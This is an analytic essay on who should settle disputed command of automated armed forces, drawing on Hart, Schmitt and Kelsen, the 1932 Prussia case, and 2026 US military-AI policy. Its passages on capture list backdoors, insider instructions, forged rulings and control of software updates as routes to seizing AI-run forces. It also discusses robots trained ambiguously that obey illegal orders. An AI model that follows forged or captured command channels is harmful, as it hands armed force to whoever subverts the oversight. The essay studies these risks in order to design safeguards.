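# Which institution should decide who commands automated armed forces when command is disputed

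## What a command dispute is, and why automated forces need an answer in advance

Command authority is the legal right to give armed forces orders that they must obey. Most constitutions give it to a single office, and it passes down through ministers and officers to the people who carry out the orders. A command dispute is a conflict over who holds that right or whether it covers a particular order. For example, two candidates may both claim the presidency and give orders to the chief of staff, or an undisputed president may order troops to stay in a city after a court has told them to leave. The arbiter is the person, body or rule that settles the dispute.

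Soldiers have often settled command disputes themselves by deciding at the time whose orders to follow. Automated forces are armed forces in which AI systems, not soldiers, carry out most orders. They would have few people in the ranks to make that decision, so someone would have to make it in advance and build it into the systems.

No country has automated armed forces yet. ARI, an American AI-policy group, points out in a 2026 paper that weapons such as the American Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have for decades been able to select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but in April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine to state that future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Vincent's *Internal Pentagon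 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans a single Autonomous Warfare Command for its drones and robots, with initial operational capability due by 1 October 2027.

### Who commands, and who settles who commands

Nearly every constitution has a rule for who commands the armed forces. A typical rule is that the president does, and the president is whoever won the last election under the electoral law. A dispute arises when people who all accept the rule disagree about how it applies, such as who won, whether the winner is still able to serve, or whether a president may give a particular order. The rule can't resolve these disagreements, so people also need to know who has the authority to settle them, and many legal systems are much vaguer about that.

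A rule can even exclude one arbiter without supplying another. Maurer (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, opens with a quotation to the effect that American law gives subordinate officers no right to review the president's decision. That rule doesn't settle what a general should do when two people claim to be president.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why law needs both kinds of answer. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a society that lives by rules of obligation alone, with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members have no way to settle doubts about what the rules are or to change the rules deliberately. Nobody has the power to make a final ruling on whether someone has broken a rule, so in all but the smallest groups, disputes over violations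 continue indefinitely. Hart thought the lack of this power was more serious than the lack of official punishment, and noted that many societies created such a power long before they set up a monopoly of force.

The remedy, on his account, is a layer of rules about rules. A *rule of recognition* supplies the mark by which people identify a valid rule: it appears in an authoritative text, for example, or Parliament enacted it. A *rule of adjudication* empowers particular people to determine, with authority, whether someone has broken a rule on a given occasion, and it lays down the procedure they must follow. (There are also rules of change, for making and repealing rules, which matter less here.)

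For armed forces, a rule of recognition is the test an order must pass to count as a command, and a rule of adjudication names who decides, in a doubtful case, whether the order has passed. A country can have a clear test but nobody with the power to apply it. The two rules also overlap. Hart observes that if a court's findings are authoritative, people will inevitably treat them as a guide to what the rules are. Similarly, an arbiter whose decision settles who is president becomes, in practice, part of the test for being president.

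Hart recognized the dangers of giving anyone that much power. In his seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he considers players who have always kept their own score and now appoint an official scorer. They get quick and final rulings, but the scorer may be mistaken, drunk or dishonest, and his rulings still count. Allowing appeals doesn't remove the problem, because appeals have to end with someone, who is also fallible. But a final ruling can be wrong, because the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and anyone can see when he misapplies it. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer announces, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

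The players help stop the one game from turning into the other, because they will put up with the odd bad ruling but not with an endless run of them. Soldiers are in roughly the same position. They may accept a doubtful ruling about who commands them but balk at a grotesque one, and a sensible arbiter takes that into account. A weapon system that accepts every ruling from its arbiter, however far the ruling departs from the law, removes this limit unless its designers build one in.

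### Four disputes

Command disputes vary in what exactly is in doubt. Four stylised cases cover most of the range.

In the *disputed count*, two people claim office after an election. One is the incumbent, the person who held the office when the dispute began. The electoral authority has declared a winner, the loser alleges fraud, and both send orders to the forces on the day the old term ends. They agree that the winner commands, but they disagree about the fact of who won.

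In *disputed fitness*, everyone accepts the election result, but the deputy declares the president too ill or confused to serve and takes over the powers of the office. The president replies that he is well. The dispute is again about a fact, but a medical one, and the people best placed to observe it are the president's own staff and cabinet, who all have something to gain or lose.

A *disputed order* comes from an undisputed president, but a court or legislature has declared it void. Military law handles this kind of dispute least well. Maurer describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior commander dissents from, disobeys or openly defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties. The stakes rose in the United States after *Trump v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute criminal immunity for acts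 within their exclusive constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts. Ghiotto (2025) argues in *(Un)lawful Orders* that the military itself should be the final check on presidents now that prosecution is so uncertain a threat.

In a *disputed emergency*, the worst of the four, a leader declares an emergency and uses it to suspend the court or legislature that would have judged whether the declaration was lawful. Many self-coups, in which someone already in office seizes unlawful powers, would look like this to the armed forces. They would have reason to doubt both the order and whether the body that could resolve that doubt still exists.

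### Why soldiers could leave the matter open

Human forces can get through all four without an agreed arbiter. A colonel with contradictory orders can ask for written confirmation, claim that his vehicles need repairs, call a friend in another regiment to learn what it is doing, or refuse outright. His choice depends heavily on what he expects the other colonels to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken human influence over institutions, notes that both the security services as organisations and the individuals in them can decline an order.

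The law has been quite vague on this point. An article in Lawfare discusses whether a senior American officer who refused to transmit a presidential nuclear order would have committed a crime under military law, assuming the order was lawful. If a question this serious is still debated, officers have clearly been working without full instructions.

Hart found the same looseness in a constitution's ultimate criteria. Some questions about them have "no answer—only answers", and a court that settles one may win acceptance of its authority to do so only after it has ruled. In the sixth chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he adds that a legal system can survive an interruption such as a revolt or an enemy occupation, and that a government returning from exile may pass a retrospective law declaring that its own law was in force throughout. People can leave the question of who ruled during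 a given period unanswered for months.

When an order reaches an automated system, the software either executes it or does not. Designers could also program the system to hold position and request confirmation, which may often be wise. But they would have to choose who receives the request, and that means choosing an arbiter. Sometimes the system cannot reach anyone. ARI describes severed communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a platform without autonomy goes inert when the link to its controllers breaks.

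Holding position also affects the outcome, because it favours whoever already holds the ground. In the disputed count, if the forces guarding the presidential palace freeze, the incumbent stays in the palace. In the disputed order, the effect depends on timing. If the troops freeze before they have moved, the court prevails, but if they freeze afterwards, they remain in the streets that the court told them to leave. A leader planning a disputed emergency would therefore benefit from deploying the forces before provoking the dispute.

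Human forces can lack an arbiter, in which case each officer decides whom to obey and the outcome is the combined result of their decisions. A single automated system always has one. If its designers named no arbiter, some feature they built for another purpose will determine which orders the system obeys, and so create a tacit arbiter. If the system obeys any order with a valid credential, the tacit arbiter is the office that issues and revokes credentials. If it obeys the most recent order, the arbiter is whoever transmits last.

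Training can have the same effect, less visibly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first, and so obey some illegal orders. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI included an instruction to respect the chain of command. That instruction leaves a similar gap, because it does not identify who is at the top of the chain when two people claim to be. Even a law-following AI, an agent designed to refuse illegal orders, would settle the dispute by its own judgment.

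Even if each machine has a default that tacitly decides whom it obeys, an automated force as a whole could still lack a single arbiter. If a country bought its systems from several suppliers with different defaults, half of them might accept one claimant and half the other. The army would then be split, without the telephone calls between colonels that sometimes keep such splits from turning into fighting.

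### Judging an arbiter

Since some arbiter will exist in any case, it should be independent of the claimants, fast, able to meet in a crisis, able to issue final decisions, and resistant to capture.

An arbiter is independent if it gains nothing by answering one way rather than the other. A rule can easily fail this test when the dispute is over a president's fitness. If the deputy alone may declare the president unfit, the deputy gains the office by doing so. A president who certifies his own health has the same conflict of interest.

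Automated forces need to know whose orders to follow sooner than human forces do. A court that examines ballots for five weeks may well give the best available answer to a disputed count, but the forces receive conflicting orders on the first afternoon. ARI, which argues for more human control over lethal engagements, asks Congress to guarantee the human operator at least five seconds, and no one can decide who is president that quickly. A slow arbiter therefore needs an interim rule about whose orders count while it deliberates. Whoever benefits from that rule commands the forces for five weeks, which may be long enough to secure power.

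An arbiter must also be able to convene during the dispute. In the disputed emergency, the leader has locked the parliament building and detained enough members to deny it a quorum. The legislature still has the legal power to end the emergency, but to use it, it needs a place to meet, enough members to vote, and a way to send the result to the forces without going through the leader's communications staff.

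A decision is final if no other body may reopen it, whether or not it is correct. South Africa nearly showed what happens without finality in a constitutional conflict of the early 1950s, which Hart recounts. The courts declared certain measures of the legislature invalid, and the legislature responded by creating a special appellate court, which reversed those judgments. The ordinary courts then declared the special court unlawful and its judgments void. Hart writes that if the government had not abandoned the special court, the two views of what counted as law would have alternated endlessly. Most legal business went on as usual because the dispute touched only one constitutional issue. A dispute over who commands the army would be harder to contain.

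The same episode illustrates capture, which is gaining control of an arbiter so that it gives the answer one claimant wants. The South African legislature disliked the existing judges' ruling, so it created an arbiter that would rule the way it wanted. More common methods are appointments, bribes and threats. Finality makes capture more tempting because nobody can correct a final ruling afterwards. The need for speed also makes capture easier, since one judge can rule faster than nine but is easier to frighten.

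Automated forces add technical ways to seize command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyber-warfare as ways of taking over the AI systems that control a military, and counts people already in power among those who might use them. Each could work just as well against the channel through which those systems receive the arbiter's ruling, so a claimant could forge a ruling without having to corrupt the arbiter.

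## Must someone have the last word? Schmitt against Kelsen

Hart's scorer has the final say on the score, but the scoring rule still binds him. Between 1929 and 1932 two constitutional lawyers argued over whether law can bind the person who has the final say in a state. Carl Schmitt, a conservative German, thought it could not, because every legal order ultimately depends on someone who may set the law aside. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian who had helped draft his country's 1920 constitution and sat on its constitutional court, thought law could bind even the highest officials if a court had the power to annul their acts. Their exchange, which Vinx translates and introduces in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (2015), ended in a lawsuit over who controlled the government and police of Prussia, Germany's largest state.

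### Schmitt's argument for a sovereign

Schmitt opens *Political Theology* (1922) with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." In a state of exception, someone suspends ordinary law to meet an emergency.

Schmitt argues that legal rules are general and assume ordinary conditions. A law that passes command to the speaker of parliament, for example, is useless if there is no longer a parliament. The drafters of a constitution cannot foresee what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end it. At most they can say who may act. No rule settles whether an emergency exists, so someone has to decide, and the same person decides what to do about it and when conditions are normal again. He stands outside the ordinary legal order because he can suspend it, but he still belongs to it because he decides whether it applies. Schmitt concludes that legal order rests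 on a decision and not on a rule, a view now known as decisionism.

He adds that all parties to a conflict within a state claim to want the public good, so agreeing on that goal does not resolve the conflict. In a disputed count, both claimants would likewise tell the army that they were defending the constitution, and both might believe it.

So far Schmitt has shown only that somebody must decide. To argue for a single decider, he relies on Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty. Bodin asked whether a prince may break his promises to the estates, the assemblies that represented his subjects, when an emergency requires it. He reasoned that if the prince had to ask the estates first, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the estates would, contrary to reason and law. Schmitt praises Bodin for treating sovereignty as indivisible.

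According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt also had an argument that doesn't depend on emergencies. It is often unclear how a rule applies to a case, and the rule's content does not determine who should decide. He inferred that an authority prior to the law must decide.

### Why Schmitt chose the president

In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt turned from defining the sovereign to choosing an officeholder. The book, which shares its title with Vinx's edition, is largely a reply to Kelsen. Schmitt considered three candidates and rejected two.

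Schmitt's case against the courts begins by distinguishing two kinds of lawsuit. In the first, a statute plainly contradicts a written clause of the constitution, and Schmitt had no objection to any ordinary court declining to apply it. In the second, which is much more common, the clause is vague and reasonable people disagree about whether the statute violates it. Schmitt thought that a court that picks one reading is writing constitutional law, which is a political act and not a judicial one. He therefore argued that sending such disputes to judges would politicise the courts, and the disputes would remain political.

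Schmitt thought parliament was unsuitable because its parties had come to pursue only the interests of their own voters. He had some evidence, since from 1930 the parties in the Reichstag, the federal parliament, could not form a majority behind any government.

That left the president, whom the people elected directly and who had the means to restore order. Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, explains that this choice makes sense only in light of what Schmitt wanted to protect. Schmitt distinguished the constitution's written clauses from the constitution proper, the basic form of political life that the German people had chosen in the revolution of 1918. A court is a natural protector of clauses, but an official with police and soldiers is better placed to defend a political order against people who want to overthrow it. Schmitt thought the president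 could infringe many of the clauses while doing so.

Vinx finds a serious inconsistency here. A president who alone decides what threatens the constitution is settling its disputed meaning just as a court would. If making constitutional law disqualifies the judges, it disqualifies him too. Schmitt also presented rights as something to protect against a parliamentary majority, and then allowed the executive to override the same rights almost without limit. (The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have revived parts of his case for executive power.)

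Schmitt's objection to courts holds only in a narrower form than he supposed, but that form matters for command disputes. A court that decides whether an emergency is genuine, or whether a president may send troops into a city, is making a choice with large political consequences, and the losing side will treat the judges as opponents. This is a reason to expect pressure on the judges, but not to let one of the litigants decide instead.

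### Kelsen's reply

Kelsen rejected the premise that applying law and deciding are different kinds of activity. His 1929 essay, *On the Nature and Development of Constitutional Adjudication*, describes law as a series of levels. A parliament that passes a statute creates new law while applying the constitution, which sets out how to legislate. A minister who issues a decree applies the statute and creates rules that rank below it. A judge applies those rules and creates a rule for a single case. Each official has some freedom to decide within the law above, and that freedom shrinks at each lower level.

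On this account, judges always decide something that the text has left open. A constitutional court decides more than a traffic court does, but the difference is one of degree, as is the difference between a judge and a president who claims to be applying the constitution's emergency powers. The president's acts also apply higher law, so someone can check whether they conform to it. Kelsen observes that emergency decrees, like statutes, may rank directly below the constitution and can therefore violate it directly, so they need the same review.

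Armed forces fit this scheme well. A constitution names a commander, a statute sets out how he may use the forces, standing orders fill in the statute, and a general's order applies all of them to one place and day. Each level settles something the one above left open, as when a colonel ordered to secure an airport chooses which roads to close. An order lies within command authority if it conforms to the level above, and Kelsen wanted a court to decide questions of that sort.

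In 1931 Kelsen answered Schmitt's book in an essay, *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?*, also in Vinx's edition. Its central objection to making the president the guardian is that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. A constitution exists to limit the people who hold power, so they are the least suited to rule on whether they have kept within its limits. The German president was issuing the emergency decrees through which chancellors had governed since 1930, and as guardian he would have been reviewing them himself.

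Kelsen thought the idea of a neutral head of state was a leftover from monarchy. In his 1929 essay he recalled the older German doctrine that a monarch's signature on a statute guaranteed that the legislature had made it properly. That doctrine gave control to the power he called "most in need of being controlled". Some of his contemporaries were then trying to develop a strong presidency on the same pattern.

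Kelsen founded a theory of law meant to be free of politics, but his best argument here, that nobody should judge his own cause, is political. Nogueira de Brito, in *Schmitt's Spectre and Kelsen's Promise*, places it in political theory rather than legal science, and finds Schmitt's defence of the president politically unconvincing. The principle excludes a president and, just as firmly, a deputy who would inherit the office. It gives weaker support to a court, since judges owe their seats to someone and may have friends among the claimants. Kelsen had reason to know this, because he lost his own seat on the Austrian court after a constitutional reform in 1929.

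### Prussia against the Reich

On 20 July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree from President Hindenburg to depose the government of Prussia, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, and put federal commissioners in charge of its ministries. The decree rested on Article 48, the constitution's emergency clause. The stated reason was public order. A few days earlier communists, Nazis and police had fought in the Prussian town of Altona. The decree also contained a charge, with no details, that Prussia had failed in its legal duties to the federation.

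Vinx describes the stated reason as a pretext. Papen's own government had helped cause the violence by lifting a ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, and he hoped the Nazis would tolerate his cabinet. Taking Prussia away from the Social Democrats would please the Nazis by relieving them of pressure from the Prussian police.

Braun's position was also weak. His coalition had lost its majority in the April 1932 election, but beforehand it had changed the rules so that a new prime minister needed an absolute majority. Nobody could assemble one, so Braun stayed on as caretaker. Each side could therefore accuse the other of abusing its office. Braun's ministers decided against violent resistance and sued in the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal in Leipzig for disputes between the federal government and the states. Several other states supported them because they feared that the federal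 government would abolish federalism.

Schmitt appeared for the federal government, and Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist, on the Prussian side. It helped Prussia that the charge of disloyalty lacked particulars, that the federal government had contributed to the disorder, and that the decree went far beyond taking control of the police. Some Prussian ministers might have accepted a federal commissioner for the police alone, but Papen had removed the whole government.

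Schmitt answered that the court should not review the substance of the president's decision. In his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich*, he also argued that apparent formalities, such as who represented Prussia, were "real and highly political" questions. If the commissioners now represented Prussia, it was unclear on whose behalf the deposed ministers were suing. In a command dispute, the claimants will disagree about who may bring the case for the same reason they disagree about who commands.

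The court ruled on 25 October, 97 days after the decree. It found that Prussia had not violated its duties and that the federal government could not permanently depose the ministers or take over all their powers. But it held that the temporary takeover of Prussia's executive was justified as a security measure. Papen's commissioners therefore kept control of the police and the administration, although Braun's ministers retained their legal position.

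Kelsen complained that the judges had let a decree take effect although they seemed to think it unconstitutional. He blamed undue deference to the president, who was responsible for carrying out the tribunal's judgments, and thought a proper constitutional court would have avoided the contradiction. Schmitt still thought the judges should have left the decree alone.

Kelsen's diagnosis seems right but incomplete. A court with the power to annul would have had less room to compromise. But it would still have needed the president, himself an interested party, to enforce its ruling against his own chancellor, and by the time it ruled the commissioners would already have held the ministries for three months. The episode is worse for Schmitt, because his guardian was supposed to stand above the parties and had issued a decree that served one side's bargaining with the Nazis.

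When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as federal commissioner for Prussia. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, joked that Papen had cleared out the republicans so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do. The tribunal had called Papen's takeover temporary, but it left one claimant in control in the meantime, and the Nazis inherited that control.

Automation would alter the weak point in this story, the gap between a judgment and its execution. If Prussia's police had been automated and had taken the tribunal's ruling as an input, Hindenburg's cooperation would have mattered much less. But if his office had controlled the channel that delivered the ruling, his cooperation would have mattered just as much.

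### Does the argument survive Schmitt's Nazism?

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before Hitler took office, but he sided with them in 1933 and became known as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. In an essay published on 1 August 1934, *The Führer Protects the Law*, he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. Rivals who thought him an opportunist pushed him out of his leading position in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never repented.

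Scholars disagree about how far this discredits Schmitt's earlier work. Sympathetic scholars, including George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, regard his Weimar writings as a separable and useful analysis of what a liberal constitution needs to function. Others, including David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher who has written at length about the Weimar jurists, see continuity between Schmitt's theory and fascist ideology.

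Schmitt's claim that rules do not apply themselves doesn't depend on his politics. Kelsen accepted that every application of law leaves something to decide, and Hart built a rule of adjudication on much the same observation. Schmitt's claim that the decider must be unbound by law is harder to separate from what he did later. On his account, no law can disqualify whoever actually manages to suspend the law. Schwab, in his introduction to *Political Theology*, traces Schmitt's Nazi involvement to a belief that people should support the legally constituted authority. A lawyer who thinks this way has little ground to object when a new sovereign starts killing people.

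Schmitt's definition is also of little practical use for choosing an arbiter. On his view, the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law and impose order, whether or not the constitution recognises that power. In a command dispute, that means whoever wins. Soldiers can't apply this test during the dispute, and automated forces could apply it even less. To obey the eventual winner, they would have to predict an outcome that depends on whom they obey.

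### From "someone" to "one person"

Schmitt needs the claim that one person has the last word on everything. His argument about rules shows only that someone must decide each dispute, and that could be a different person each time. Every night watch on a ship has an officer in charge, but it need not be the same officer for every watch.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point in legal terms. Modern legal systems contain rules of competence, which say who may settle which question. A law can send election disputes to one body, questions about a president's health to another and the legality of orders to a third. Each body's answer may bind people even when it is wrong, and to that extent Schmitt was entitled to quote Thomas Hobbes's remark that authority, not truth, makes the law. But the power to give a final answer can still be limited, just as Hart's scorer can make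 a final ruling on a goal but cannot cancel the match.

Schmitt replied that the boundaries between these bodies are themselves open to dispute, and that when two of them claim authority over the same question, someone must choose between them. Such a clash occurred in South Africa in the 1950s, when two sets of courts each declared the other's judgments void. That conflict shows that badly drawn boundaries are dangerous, but it doesn't show that a healthy state keeps a sovereign in reserve. In many Western democracies, nobody could suspend the whole of the law. These democracies may be poorly prepared for a catastrophe, but it would be odd to say that they have no legal order.

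Schmitt's argument from emergencies has a similar gap. Because nobody can predict an emergency, the power to deal with it may have to be broad. But his own account contains three separate questions: whether there is an emergency, what measures it calls for, and whether it is over. The unpredictability of emergencies doesn't require one person to answer all three. Schmitt's historical study of dictatorship supplies a counterexample. The Roman dictator could use force outside the law, but others appointed him for a limited time to defend the existing republic, so he had extraordinary powers without being sovereign in Schmitt's sense.

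Schmitt conceded that time limits, mutual controls and lists of powers would make the question of sovereignty less important, though he denied that they would remove it. This concession matters a great deal to someone designing a command system, because making the question less important is most of what they hope to achieve.

Dyzenhaus goes further and argues that the law can still bind officials in an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that judges, legislators and officials can hold emergency measures to the rule of law if they build institutions to do it, and he warns against controls so weak that they only make lawless action look legal. His view depends on officials who want to uphold the law, so it is a better guide to designing these institutions than to predicting how they will hold up against a self-coup, where the plotter already holds office.

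### The last word in a programmed system

Suppose a country programs its automated forces to obey whomever the electoral court certifies as president. In an ordinary disputed count, nobody has to decide on the day who commands them. The court certifies a winner, the systems check the certificate, and the loser's orders have no effect. This looks like a rule that applies itself, which Schmitt thought impossible.

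But unless the programmed rule was sealed permanently, somebody can rewrite it. If the defence ministry controls updates and its minister backs the loser, he can replace the electoral court with a different certifier, or add an exception for "national emergencies" and declare one. He can also change the list of keys that count as the court's signature. The court's decision then stands only as long as he tolerates it. Whoever can change the rule is therefore the last arbiter, whatever the rule provides. In an automated force, that person holds the power to suspend valid law, which Bodin thought was the true mark of sovereignty and the source of a ruler's other powers.

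Control over software updates would also be less constrained than the power Schmitt described. His sovereign needed the support of a large and powerful enough part of society for his declaration to have any effect. Papen needed officials and policemen to accept his commissioners. A minister with update rights might need only a few engineers. Schwab compares Schmitt's sovereign to someone who sleeps through normal times and wakes in a crisis. An update key can also lie unused until a crisis, but others may not notice when somebody uses it.

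Freezing the program would not solve the problem. Software has faults that someone must repair, and an enemy may destroy the electoral court or the facility that holds its keys. Schmitt's point about unforeseen emergencies applies fully to the second case, because a frozen system would keep waiting for a certificate that no one could issue. Its designers would have had the last word years earlier, without knowing the facts.

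Kelsen treats the power to change the rule as another legal power, with its own holders and procedure. He distinguishes states by whether changing the constitution is harder than passing an ordinary law. In an absolute monarchy it isn't, because every expression of the monarch's will is binding, so whether a law is constitutional has no practical importance. An automated force is in the same position if one office can both issue orders and change the test for valid orders. Its restrictions on unlawful orders would have little effect, like basic rights that an ordinary statute can override.

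To avoid this, a designer would have to separate the two powers and make the second harder to use than the first. Changing the test might require the consent of a legislative committee and a court, a public notice, a waiting period, and installation by people who answer to neither claimant. A court could annul a change that skipped a step, provided the systems were built to restore the earlier version after an annulment. The rule against judging one's own cause would bar the incumbent and his ministry from holding the power alone. This is awkward because the ministry buys and maintains the systems, and would otherwise acquire the power by default.

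Schmitt would ask who decides whether a change to the rule followed the procedure. It must be a body whose ruling on that point is final, but which cannot write the new rule or issue orders under it. He could then ask what happens if several of these bodies collude, or if an attack kills their members. No procedure can rule out collusion, and protecting the power to change the rule from people who want to seize it is a separate problem. If an attack kills the members, the Roman pattern is more promising than a sovereign. One body could declare that the normal procedure has become impossible, a different one could then make a temporary change, and the systems would return to the old rule on a fixed date unless the legislature had approved the new one.

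## Deferring to the incumbent executive

The simplest rule to program is that the forces obey the incumbent until someone proves that another person holds the office. It needs no new institution, and it matches what most armies ordinarily do. It also puts the incumbent close to the position Schmitt wanted for the German president, so Kelsen's objection to judging one's own cause applies directly. But there are serious arguments for the rule, and American law and practice already lean towards it.

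### The case for one commander

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single executive in Federalist 70 (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He held that good government needs an energetic executive, and that energy depends first on having one person in charge. He argued that one person decides faster and keeps secrets better than a committee, and that if two people share the office, their disagreements can block vital measures in an emergency. He also thought voters could more easily blame one person for a failure, because members of a council could blame each other.

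A command dispute creates the divided executive that Hamilton feared. If the forces halted whenever two people claimed to command them, any losing candidate could disable them by filing a claim, and a foreign enemy would have good reason to encourage or forge one a few hours before attacking. Under a rule of deference to the incumbent, a claim changes nothing until the claimant proves it, so there is much less to gain from a false one.

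Automation strengthens the argument about speed. In its 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it and, according to NDTV, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At that speed the forces can't wait for an arbiter, and the incumbent's standing orders and credentials are already in the system. A challenger would have to enrol during the dispute, when a forged enrolment is most likely. If every supplier's systems defer to the incumbent, the army also doesn't split between claimants.

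Hamilton, though, argued only that one person should hold the executive power, not that this person should decide whether he still holds it. He also thought the executive was safe only if it depended on the people, and that slow deliberation is usually good for a legislature. Someone could accept all of Federalist 70 and still want another body to decide who the single commander is.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legislatures and courts can't effectively restrain a modern executive. Legislatures act too late and delegate too broadly, and judges, who know less than the officials they review, defer to them in emergencies. Posner and Vermeule think most of the restraint comes from politics. Presidents need votes, public support and the cooperation of people who don't trust them, so they often bind themselves voluntarily, for example by appointing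 members of the other party or inviting an outside review. Posner and Vermeule also think Americans exaggerate the danger of dictatorship, partly because wealthy democracies rarely collapse into it. If they are right, deferring to the incumbent carries little risk, because the serious restraints on a president don't depend on the chain of command.

### What American law gives the president

The Constitution makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". Read broadly, that clause reserves some military decisions to the president alone, and a statute that interferes with them is void. Prakash's *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* collects examples of this reading from administrations of both parties. Justice Department lawyers under Bill Clinton claimed that only the president could choose who exercises tactical control over American troops. Under George W. Bush, they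 said presidential power was "at its zenith" when the president directs military operations. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all argued that Congress could not restrict transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay.

None of these administrations defined the limits of the power. In 1952, Justice Robert Jackson complained that presidential advisers could not say where it "begins or ends". As attorney general in 1940, Jackson had himself relied on the clause to get around statutory limits on military aid to Britain.

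Prakash, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends a much narrower reading. In the eighteenth century, "commander in chief" was an ordinary title, which he compares to "editor in chief". Britain had hundreds of commanders in chief, each leading a particular unit and almost all answering to another. Parliament directed them too, often intrusively, just as the Continental Congress directed George Washington. On Prakash's reading, the clause gives the president the powers of the highest general and admiral, but no military authority that Congress can't regulate. Early presidents signed and tried to carry out laws that regulated military operations in detail. The president still has far more control over the forces than any general, but the extra control comes from his other constitutional powers, such as appointing officers and vetoing bills.

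The two readings give different answers when an order is disputed. If a statute barred armed robots from American cities during an election and the president sent them in, the order might be valid and the statute void on the broad reading, while on the narrow reading the order would fall outside his command authority. Neither reading helps with a disputed vote count, because both describe what the president may do and assume it is clear who the president is. Prakash shows that Congress could direct commanders, but not that a lieutenant or a machine may set aside a president's order based on its own reading of a statute.

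Until a court rules, the executive branch chooses between the readings. The legal opinions of the attorney general, and of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acting for him, bind the rest of the branch by long practice. President Trump's executive order of February 2025 goes further and makes his and the attorney general's interpretations of law controlling for all executive employees in their official work. The usual justification is that a government can't function if each agency applies its own version of the law. Most lawyers accept that the president must still obey a court's judgment in a case where the government is a party. But at the start of a command dispute there is no judgment, and the incumbent's lawyers advise the people who operate the forces.

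### The 2026 memorandum and the missing judge

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, applies this approach to military AI. It orders agencies to adopt AI quickly while "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command" and defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective".

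The definition requires that the person giving the order be in the properly designated line and that the purpose be lawful. This is better than a bare instruction to obey the head of state, because an order to arrest the legislature would fail the second test. However, the memorandum doesn't name anyone to apply either test. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", without specifying whose objectives. Under a closing clause, the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a governor or a rival claimant could not sue under it to enforce the lawful-purpose test. By default, the executive and its lawyers decide whether an order meets both tests.

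In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, says that Congress should decide what counts as lawful use, rather than the AI company, the executive or the courts. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on accountable human commanders but thinks it works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. Deferring to the incumbent has the same weakness, because it is safe only if the incumbent would have obeyed the law anyway.

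The memorandum is much firmer about companies. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a system the forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the federal government's "knowledge and approval". As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The background was a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contractual bans on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

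The ban on kill switches is reasonable, because a company that could switch off an army during a disputed election would be an arbiter nobody had chosen. But the ban also leaves the executive as the only party able to stop or change the systems, and in a disputed count both claimants would say they spoke for the federal government. Changes would probably be frequent. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that models in the field benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, and that small changes to the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. A claimant who controlled approvals would therefore have many routine chances to change whose orders the systems follow.

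The memorandum also gave the secretary of war 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the main American policy on such weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". That policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets rules for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not specify whose judgment counts if two people claim to command.

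It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to the definitions. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton treated a revision as a proposal under debate. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. Until a revised text is published, the only published meaning of "respect the chain of command" is the memorandum's definition.

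### Merryman and the general with two orders

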